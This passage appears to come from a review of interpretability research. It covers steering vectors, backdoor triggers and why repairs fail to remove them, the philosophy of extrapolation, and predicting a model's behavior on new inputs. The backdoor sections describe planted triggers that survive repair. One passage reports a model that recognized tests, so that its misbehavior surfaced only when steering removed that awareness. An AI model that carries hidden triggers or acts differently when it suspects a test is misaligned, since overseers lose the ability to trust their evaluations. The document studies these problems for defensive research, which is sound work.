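Real activations show the same kind of cancellation. Braun divided the length of the individual differences by the length of the resulting vector. This ratio would be 1 if all the differences were identical, and it is 5 in dataset B. It averaged about 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. The individual differences had similar lengths in both groups, so the ratio was higher for the hardest datasets mainly because their differences pointed in less consistent directions.

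Another good predictor was how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separated along the steering direction. If the two groups overlap a lot, adding the same vector to every activation can't reliably move one from one group to the other.

But differences can also agree for the wrong reason. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs of prompts produced nearly the same vector as the full training set, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. Yet these vectors were no more reliable than the others. The differences probably agreed because every pair contained the same two instructions, so every difference included the contrast between them. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviors with one type of prompt, but it doesn't show that the shared direction represents the behavior.

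Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behavior, and that better training prompts can't fix it. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions. The experiment also tested all seven vectors in the same format, so it can't rule out that some would do better than others in a new format.

### Vectors for simple tasks

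Steering vectors for simple tasks carry over to new prompts much better. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors for tasks such as giving a word's antonym. Each vector is again a difference of means, this time between prompts that include worked examples of the task and prompts that don't. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. For antonyms they included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?" Nadaf then tested the vector from each template on the other seven, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters, for a total of 4,032 combinations.

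These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Accuracy on the same template | Accuracy on other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most vectors lost little or nothing on a new template, and whether the two templates had the same style made no measurable difference. When transfer was poor, the vector had usually been weak on its own template too. The vectors also don't seem to work by promoting particular answers. When Nadaf translated them directly into words, most of the output was gibberish, even for vectors that produced over 90% accuracy. A vector that specifies which operation to perform, and leaves the answer to later layers, has a better chance of working in a new sentence.

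These results look somewhat better than they would in practice, for two reasons. Nearly every template names or describes its task, so the model can often work out what to do without the vector. Steering still raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but it worked best on tasks the model could already do. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and steering strengths, but someone using a vector on an unfamiliar prompt would have to choose both in advance.

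The cosine similarity between the vectors from two templates barely predicted transfer, explaining at most an additional 1.1% of the variance once Nadaf accounted for the task. This is consistent with Braun's predictor, which compares the individual differences behind one vector, whereas Nadaf compared finished vectors with each other. Edge overlap predicted circuit transfer similarly poorly.

Much of the disagreement with Tan and colleagues probably arises because Nadaf's new templates reword the same task, while Tan and colleagues sometimes instructed the model to do the opposite of what the vector is for.

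### Repairing a backdoor with a known trigger

The trigger for a backdoor doesn't have to be a phrase. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger for an image classifier as a small change π to an image x for which

P(f(π(x)) = t) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here f(π(x)) is the class the model assigns to the changed image, t is the attacker's target class, and ε is a small number. A trigger's success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

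Abad and colleagues planted backdoors with four kinds of trigger in two types of classifier, then tried to remove them. In the most direct repair, they trained the model on correctly labeled images that contained the known trigger. The trigger's success rate fell to about chance, except for a kind of trigger that looks different on every image. But the model still often assigned the target class to other altered images that didn't contain the known trigger.

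Two published repair methods, BAN and NAD, mostly blocked the known trigger but not the other altered images, so a test of the known trigger alone would have suggested that both had worked. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons in ways that expose the backdoor. On a dataset with ten classes, where chance is about 10%, it reduced the known trigger's success rate to 8–21%, but the other altered images still succeeded 74–87% of the time. NAD retrains a model to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. It reduced the known trigger's success rate to 7–10%, but the other images still succeeded 63–85% of the time.

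Abad and colleagues explain this with a direction much like a steering vector. They subtract the average internal features of normal images from those of the same images with the trigger, and scale the result to length 1. In one unrepaired model, they moved the features of normal images along this direction without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Other changes to an image can also move its features in this direction, as the trigger does.

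It is harder to prove that the altered images use the backdoor. Image classifiers without backdoors also make mistakes on slightly altered images, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a model can assign an image to the target class for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The altered images did move the model's features in the backdoor direction, but that direction also raises the target class's score, so images misclassified for other reasons might move the features the same way. A better control would be to make such images for a model that never had a backdoor and measure how often it assigns them to the target class. Each alteration was also specific to one picture and one model, so the researchers didn't find a second pattern that works on every picture, as the original triggers mostly do.

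### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

Repairs can also do more than their designers intended. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with one to eight billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words:

- two that switch the output to French or German
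- two that make it very positive or very negative
- two that produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- two that put everything in capitals or in lowercase

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by a normal continuation. They then tested each trigger on 1,000 new texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone doesn't explain their removal. Removing a backdoor had little effect on the model's scores on three standard benchmarks of general ability.

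The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, their success rates stayed close to 100% on average after backdoors in the other groups were removed.

The effect doesn't depend on planting all the backdoors at the same time. The Gaperon models had learned their French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor.

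To find out why some removals transfer, they compared the changes that different removals make inside the model. For prompts that contain the trigger of backdoor b, let d_i(ℓ) be the average distance between component ℓ's activation before and after removal i. The difference between removal i and the removal of b itself is

D(i, b) = Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|,

summed over all attention heads and MLP blocks. The smaller this difference, the less often trigger b still worked, with rank correlations from about 0.7 to 0.95 across the six models. The relationship looked more like a threshold than a straight line. Trigger b kept working until D fell to a certain level, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

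These correlations probably overstate how well D explains transfer, because they include many steps from each training run, and both quantities tend to fall during training. D also doesn't account for direction, so if two removals move a head's activation equally far in opposite directions, the changes count as identical.

### The trigger's path and the shared state

The two studies are consistent if a backdoor has two stages: the trigger puts the model into some internal state, and that state then produces the behavior. A repair that breaks the link between a trigger and the state protects only against inputs that use that link, while a repair that changes the state or its effects should affect every trigger that leads to the state.

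Abad and colleagues' interpretation of their results matches the first case. After a repair, the known trigger no longer moves the features as far in the backdoor direction, but the last layer apparently still favors the target class whenever something else moves them that way. The backdoor thus seems to survive the repair, much as knowledge can survive unlearning.

The language backdoors look more like the second case. Bouger and colleagues cite work on Gaperon by Lasnier and colleagues, who found that the heads activated by the triggers largely overlap with the ones that normally control the output language. If the French and German triggers both rely on these heads, training that changes how the heads respond to one trigger could easily affect the other. For the fixed sentences, Bouger and colleagues suggest that the model uses a broader or more robust mechanism, which the other removals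 don't change enough.

A less encouraging explanation is that the model may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words, since all eight triggers consist of three rare words. That would still be a shared state, but one so close to the input that a trigger of another form could bypass it. This can't fully explain the results, because the fixed-sentence triggers have the same form and mostly kept working. Bouger and colleagues also replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, since other pairs had affected each other more strongly from the start.

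The studies also differ in how thoroughly they tested the repairs. Bouger and colleagues tried only the triggers they already knew, whereas Abad and colleagues looked for new inputs after each repair. A language model in which all eight triggers have stopped working might still fail a test like Abad and colleagues'.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has hidden. This could work if the attacker's backdoor shares enough of its internal state with the planted ones. But a developer can't use D to check this, because calculating D requires knowing the attacker's trigger and having a model with that backdoor already removed.

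## The argument that only an explanation of mechanism covers untested cases

A developer who suspects a hidden backdoor wants to know how a repair will hold up against a trigger that nobody has seen. No test can answer this directly, because there is no input to test. Many researchers conclude that forecasts about untried inputs require an explanation of how the network produces the behavior. Their argument comes down to three premises:

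1. Patching and ablation measure what a change does on the inputs that researchers sampled.
2. A forecast for another kind of input needs a reason to think that the same process runs there.
3. Only knowledge of that process, and of the conditions under which it runs, supplies such a reason.

If all three are true, nobody can justify a prediction about untried cases without an explanation of the mechanism.

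Few would dispute the first premise. An ablation score is an average over particular prompts, and the two invented networks described at the start had identical averages but responded differently to the same ablation on template B.

The second premise is slightly too strong. To forecast an intervention's effect on a new input, researchers only need the component they change to do the same job there. The rest of the process can differ. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 finds the right name through different signals depending on which name comes first, but it copies the name to the output either way. Ablating it should therefore have a similar effect on both kinds of prompt. With that correction, the second premise also seems right, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on the third.

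### Generalizations with a limited range

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) that explanations in fields like biology and economics need invariant generalizations, meaning ones that would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes, and don't have to appeal to laws of nature. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalization can be invariant despite having exceptions, or only within a limited region. His earlier paper, *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), connects this to counterfactuals by arguing that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different.

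*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, on the Brains Blog, illustrates the idea with a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so they never learn to read. Genes for dark skin cause illiteracy there, but they wouldn't in a society that taught everyone. The claim "ablating this head removes the behavior" can be true in the same limited way. It might hold for any names in one sentence frame but fail in another.

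Woodward's standard supports part of the argument, because it makes the value of an explanation depend on the range of changes it covers. But it doesn't support the claim that only an explanation of mechanism covers untested cases. By that standard, an ablation result already explains a little, since researchers can use it to predict what would happen if they removed the component on prompts like the ones they tested. They can find out how far the result extends by trying more kinds of prompt, without knowing any of the steps between the component and the output.

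### From rats to people

Medicine has a similar problem. Researchers can give a suspected poison to rats but not to people, so they have to decide whether a result in rats also holds for humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines such inferences in the book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over from one species to another unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. Steel objects that the less researchers know about the two species, the fewer relevant differences they can name, and the more they can conclude under this policy. A better policy would be to check first that the same mechanism operates in both species. But to check that a poison acts in humans as it does in rats, researchers would apparently need to know already how it acts in humans, and then they wouldn't need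 the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

To solve this problem, Steel proposes comparative process tracing, which compares only the stages where the two species are likely to differ in ways that matter. Trott recounts the book's main example, aflatoxins, a group of toxins that cause cancer in rats, though studies in mice found no such effect. Researchers needed to know which animal is the better guide to humans. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Aflatoxins also bind to DNA in rat liver cells, which then have unusually many mutations of one particular kind. Researchers have produced the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat is the better model, without tracing the whole path to cancer in a living person.

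The processes didn't have to be identical either. Human cells showed more of this DNA binding than rat cells, so the effect in rats could serve as a rough lower bound for the effect in humans. (Trott points out that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in live animals, which might account for some of the difference.)

In a neural network, the discovery set corresponds to the rats and the new prompt to the humans. A researcher who knows the steps of a computation could check one informative step on the new prompt instead of repeating the whole analysis, but choosing that step is hard. Munigety's name directions in GPT-2 small were still strongly active in a new sentence frame, yet ablating them had only about half the effect, so checking their activity would have been misleading.

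The comparison fails in one important respect, because running a network on a new prompt takes little compute and harms no one. Researchers can therefore test any prompt they can write down instead of extrapolating to it. They still need to extrapolate because there are too many possible prompts to test, and because some of the most important ones, such as an attacker's trigger, are unknown.

Steel also discusses interventions that change a system's causal structure. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village made a second rice crop possible each year, and at first nearly everyone benefited. But two crops required faster harvests, so landowners rented combine harvesters and hired fewer laborers. Someone who understood the old village economy perfectly could still have predicted the project's effects incorrectly. Further training can change a network's causal structure in this way, so an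 accurate explanation of the original model may not apply to the new one.

Not all philosophers who like Steel's method accept that extrapolation requires it. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls it the best analysis so far but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without it. *Extrapolation of causal effects* expresses doubt that the method would help much in typical policy work, where the aim is to predict what a future intervention will do. Forecasting the effect of an edit to a network is the same kind of prediction.

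### The case for understanding the mechanism

Some interpretability researchers still aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. They argue that knowing the mechanism makes it possible to distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same outward behavior, such as whether a model is well-behaved or only pretending to be. They also expect this knowledge to stay useful for longer. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, whereas someone who fixed a program by changing settings at random doesn't know what might break it again.

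Proponents of this argument can point to progress in small models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. For behaviors about as complex as indirect object identification, researchers found circuits in these models with only around half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The circuits still work when the rest of the network is fixed at its average values over general training text, which is a harder test than using averages over the task's own prompts. But these models are unusual, and Wu and colleagues tested models of this type and found no sign that sparsity made different prompt templates share a circuit.

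Critics of the program think a complete explanation is out of reach. To be sure what a network will do, a researcher would have to explain the mechanism and also show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. Backup heads and negative name movers make that difficult to show.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends this argument on philosophical grounds. It compares a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only because of the oracle's record. An explanation lets them judge the reasons for the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want an explanation to reproduce the model's outputs through intermediate steps that match the model's activations at each layer.

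This standard is stricter than ordinary faithfulness, but it doesn't cover untested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the match "over some data distribution", so an explanation could match every step on one set of prompts and none on another.

### An algorithm that fits any network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, go further into what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. Their basic condition is

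τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding change. The mapping τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is met if changing the network, running it and translating its state gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

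In one of their examples, the task is to judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers had found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating its activation space, because no separate group of neurons held either intermediate result.

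A rotation is a relatively simple mapping. If any mapping is allowed, the condition rules out almost nothing. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, so every such network would count as implementing every such algorithm. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm and that its layers are roughly reversible.

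Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of "implement", since the mapping does give researchers control over the network on those inputs. But they don't think every such algorithm is a good explanation. A variable found by a powerful search may exist only on the inputs used in the search, and the risk of such overfitting grows as search methods improve. Explanations are most useful when they predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If a child can judge whether two faces have the same expression but fails when arrows replace the faces, the child has learned something narrower than "sameness".

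So an algorithm can match a network under every intervention tried and still give no assurance about new inputs. Researchers also need evidence that the network will sort those inputs into the same variables, and Geiger and colleagues test for this partly by checking whether the algorithm succeeds on new inputs. But if an account counts as a good explanation only when it predicts new cases, then the third premise, that only good explanations predict new cases, is trivially true and doesn't help researchers find one.

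### Testing many different inputs

Perhaps researchers don't need to understand a network if they test it widely enough. If an edit works on all n randomly sampled prompts, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts, that bound is about 0.1%. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

But the guarantee applies only to prompts from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose a backdoor responds to one particular sequence of three tokens in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so random testing would almost certainly miss the trigger, but the attacker who chose it would succeed on the first try.

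Researchers can sample different kinds of prompt as well as more prompts of one kind, as Nadaf did with eight templates for each task. But they have to decide which differences to include. For instance, someone who varied only the wording of the indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small would have missed the effect of name order. Knowing the mechanism can suggest what to vary, but a researcher could also find such differences by trial and error.

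A deliberate search for failures, like Abad and colleagues' search for altered images, is stronger than random testing. It can show that a repair has failed, but if it finds nothing, there may still be failures that are hard to find.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Another objection is that researchers may not be able to tell which explanation is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases in which the inputs differ.

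They searched in both of the directions that interpretability research usually takes:

- Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit alone and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
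- Starting from an algorithm, they took two candidates and looked for places in the network where each one's intermediate values might be. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each candidate.

Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, and no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second.

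These networks are tiny, and the result may not carry over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of operations increased, up to four. A language model learns far more tasks, so fewer alternative explanations may fit it. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

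Méloux and colleagues suggest two kinds of reply. One is to accept that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if people can use it to predict and control behavior well enough. The other is to set stricter criteria for explanations, such as requiring a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one.

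The first reply works in some cases for someone who wants to forecast the effect of an intervention. If two explanations agree about every input and intervention that matters, the forecast is the same whichever one is right. If they disagree about a new input, researchers can run the network on it and reject at least one of them. The reply has a problem when the explanations disagree about inputs that nobody can produce or thinks to try, which are the cases where the argument for explanations was supposed to be strongest.

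### Coarse predictions and fine detail

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that studying the internal details of an advanced AI system may be the wrong way to predict its behavior. Some complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their exact behavior faster than running them. Rough predictions may still be possible. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and ecologists can estimate the mix of trees in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. According to the essay, coarse models like these will probably hold up better in new conditions, though they can answer fewer questions.

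A reader, Erik, replied in the comments that internal details can support coarse predictions too. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is in a test environment and that much of its later behavior depends on the result. That would be an important warning even if they couldn't predict what the model would do next.

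The reply is convincing within its scope, because whether an edit will survive a paraphrase is a fairly coarse question. But the essay is right that detailed measurements don't automatically give better forecasts. Causal tracing of individual facts hardly helped Hase and colleagues predict which edits would succeed. Causal tracing doesn't fully explain the mechanism, though, so this result doesn't show that a full explanation would predict as poorly.

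### Judging methods by their usefulness

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse engineering but has largely given up on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, then measure progress toward it with a proxy task on current models. It also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work.

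Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector by contrasting prompts that told the model it was being tested with prompts that told it that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse engineering did not help at all here.

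The team also has evidence against the idea that understandable components transfer better. It predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable sparse autoencoder features would outperform other classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs, and this was mostly false. However, a readable label for a feature is far from an explanation of how the model uses it.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task justifies broader conclusions only if it rules out internal explanations under which a model would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They think the classifiers failed because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new inputs.

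The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only open admissions of lying, and it tells researchers to test their methods on other distributions. It also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so an explanation that predicted new cases well would pass its test. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how researchers should spend their time.

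The steering example also leaves the question of transfer open. The vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The 8% rate therefore shows that the original 0% was misleading, but it doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave in real use, where it might not suspect a test at all.

### Stating the range of a claim

Joshi and colleagues take a middle position. They don't require a complete explanation, and they don't think that success on test tasks is enough. They want researchers to state what quantity they estimated, which interventions they used, which rival explanations their evidence can't distinguish, and when the conclusion should carry over to other inputs. For Munigety's experiments on name mover 9.9, a statement in this spirit might look like this:

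- Quantity: the average share of the logit gap restored by patching the head.
- Intervention: copying the head's clean activation into a corrupted run at the last word of the prompt.
- Rival explanations left open: any account in which the head delivers the name to the output, however it finds that name.
- Inputs: the original prompts, a set with new places and objects, and a set with one new sentence frame.

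The third item makes the non-uniqueness problem more manageable, because a researcher can limit claims to what all the surviving explanations have in common. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, two networks can respond identically to every intervention tried so far and still respond differently to a new one.

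How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. In their view, steering may require identifying only the right group of directions in activation space, while knowledge editing requires identifying the individual directions in that group.

Causal inference also has a theory of transportability, which specifies when an effect measured in one population applies to another. Joshi and colleagues suggest using it for edits, but leave open whether it could predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts the edit will cover. Their framework is therefore more useful for identifying a forecast's assumptions than for making the forecast.

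They also surveyed 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their methods. They sorted evidence and wording into three levels: correlations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. They counted a claim as too strong if its wording belonged to a higher level than its method. For instance, activation patching shows the effect of an intervention, but "the circuit" suggests that no other circuit would suffice.

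By this standard, 53.5% of the claims were too strong. The average rate was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64%) than in applied work (35%). Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the overstatement.

These percentages depend heavily on how the claims were coded. Joshi and colleagues counted words like "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims and ignored hedges such as "may". When they reclassified cases based only on conventional phrases, the overall figure fell to 47%. Language models did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording. When the main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it rated only 41.9% of the claims as too strong. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.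 The survey also mostly measured causal wording, so it doesn't measure how often researchers overstate the range of inputs to which a finding applies.

### How much knowledge a forecast needs

The word "only" in this argument is disputed, partly because partial knowledge of a mechanism can support a useful prediction. ROME's key depends only on the text up to the end of the subject's name. Anyone who knows this can predict that an edit will usually survive a change in the words after the name, without knowing how the model uses the fact later. Guo and colleagues likewise needed only a rough distinction between looking up a fact and extracting it to choose MLP blocks for unlearning, and the unlearning carried over to multiple-choice questions.

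A more detailed account can still lead to wrong predictions if it leaves out the conditions under which it applies. For example, the three-step algorithm for indirect objects leads to a wrong prediction when a prompt repeats the right answer. Even if this means the algorithm was an incomplete explanation, researchers learned where it was incomplete by running the new prompts.

Predicting a network's behavior on an untested input requires some evidence about what that input has in common with the tested ones. Knowledge of the mechanism can provide that evidence, but so can tests on varied prompts, which usually take less work. The argument that only an explanation of mechanism will do is strongest for inputs that nobody can sample or describe, such as an attacker's trigger. But to rule out every such trigger, an explanation would have to cover every route by which an input could set off the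 behavior. That is close to complete reverse engineering, which Nanda's team considers far out of reach.

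## Experiments that predicted behavior on new inputs from a model's internals

Several research groups have tested whether knowledge of a network's internals improves predictions about new inputs. They study a network on familiar inputs and then check whether their findings still describe or predict what it does on out-of-distribution inputs. Two groups predicted behavior with accuracy well above chance, although one relied partly on attention patterns that the network didn't seem to need.

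### Simplified versions that drift from the original

Explanations of a network usually simplify it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a simplification that is accurate on familiar data stays accurate on other data. They trained small two-layer transformers to continue strings of brackets such as "{[()]", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The training strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

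A known algorithm solves this task in two steps:

1. The first attention layer works out the nesting depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the average over t brackets is depth/t. For "{[()]" the average is 1/5, so the depth is 1.
2. The second attention layer finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth. Here it is "{", so the next closing bracket has to be "}".

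The trained models seemed to work in much the same way. They were almost perfect on new strings with up to ten levels of nesting and about 75% accurate on deeper ones.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, in one version by keeping only the directions along which its activations varied most on 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new sequences, their predictions differed considerably, even though the original still got almost all of them right. The simplified model seems to have kept a coarse feature, whether the depth is odd or even, and lost the finer differences that the original relies on for unfamiliar strings.

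Another simplification slightly overestimated the model's accuracy on deeper nesting, whereas the previous one had underestimated the model. This version gave all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring token, and it otherwise matched the original model closely. The original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but still gets the answer wrong because it also attends to other tokens.

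Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Within Java, nesting the code more deeply than in training made no clear difference. Simplifying a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the code had the largest effect. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

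Later work found the same problem in the tools that researchers now use on large models. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which approximate an MLP block in a similar way. Both learn a fixed set of directions from familiar text. On a different kind of text, the model's activations vary mainly along other directions, so the learned set captures less of them. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as

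Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(learned)‖,

where Π(new) projects activations onto the main directions for the new text and Π(learned) projects them onto the main learned directions. They prove upper and lower bounds on the extra error, both proportional to Δ². Their remedy rotates the learned directions to fit the new text, and it worked at least as well as retraining on that text. But it requires a sample of activations from the new text, so it can correct an explanation for inputs that researchers already have, but not for inputs they have yet to see.

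*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that were learned only from text but also respond appropriately to images, though it calls this result very preliminary. The result is compatible with Lim and colleagues' findings, because a feature can respond to the right images even if the full set of features misses much of what the model computes. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers find no deception circuit in a simplified model, they can't conclude that the original has none.

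### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a given prompt correctly. They used five tasks:

- indirect object identification
- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects
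- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from.

For each task, the researchers took an account of the mechanism from earlier research and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the network represents the account's main variable. In the city task, this variable is the country, which they found in layers 13 and 14 at the end of the city's name.

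Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the variable explains the model's answer. Suppose a prompt lists two cities in Suriname with their country and then asks about Lyon, and the model answers "Suriname". (The example is invented, but the researchers used prompts like this.) The method then works as follows:

1. Save the part of the activation at "Lyon" that represents the country.
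2. Copy it into runs on k other prompts, all of which the model answers correctly by itself.
3. Count how often the patched runs give the same answer as the original prompt.

The score is

f = (1/k) Σ 1[answer in patched run i = answer to the new prompt],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. If the patched runs answer "France", the model did retrieve the right country, but something else in the prompt determined its answer. The score is then low, which correctly predicts that "Suriname" is wrong. Nobody has to tell the method where Lyon is.

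Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using either the activations that represent the causal variable or "background" activations outside it. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

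On prompts like those used to develop the methods, a probe on the causal variable had an average AUC of 0.90 across the five tasks, compared with 0.73 for a probe on background activations. Counterfactual simulation also averaged 0.90. The researchers then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task itself the same. These are the results for six of them:

| Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Probe on causal variable | Probe on background | Best confidence score |
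|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency symbol | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Names written in Chinese | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| City and country labels in another language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Example cities all in Suriname | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

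Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Across all ten changes, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.78 and the one on background activations averaged 0.68. That gap of 0.10 was smaller than the 0.17 gap on familiar prompts. When the researchers reworded the indirect-object prompts, the background probe did better, with 0.75 against 0.67. Measuring the causal variable therefore helps on average, but most of the robustness seems to come from testing whether the variable still plays its causal role.

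The results for the city task are the most convincing. Huang and colleagues varied the country of the two example cities. The model's accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUC of the best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. Counterfactual simulation therefore predicted the model's mistakes equally well when there were more of them, which is when a warning is most useful.

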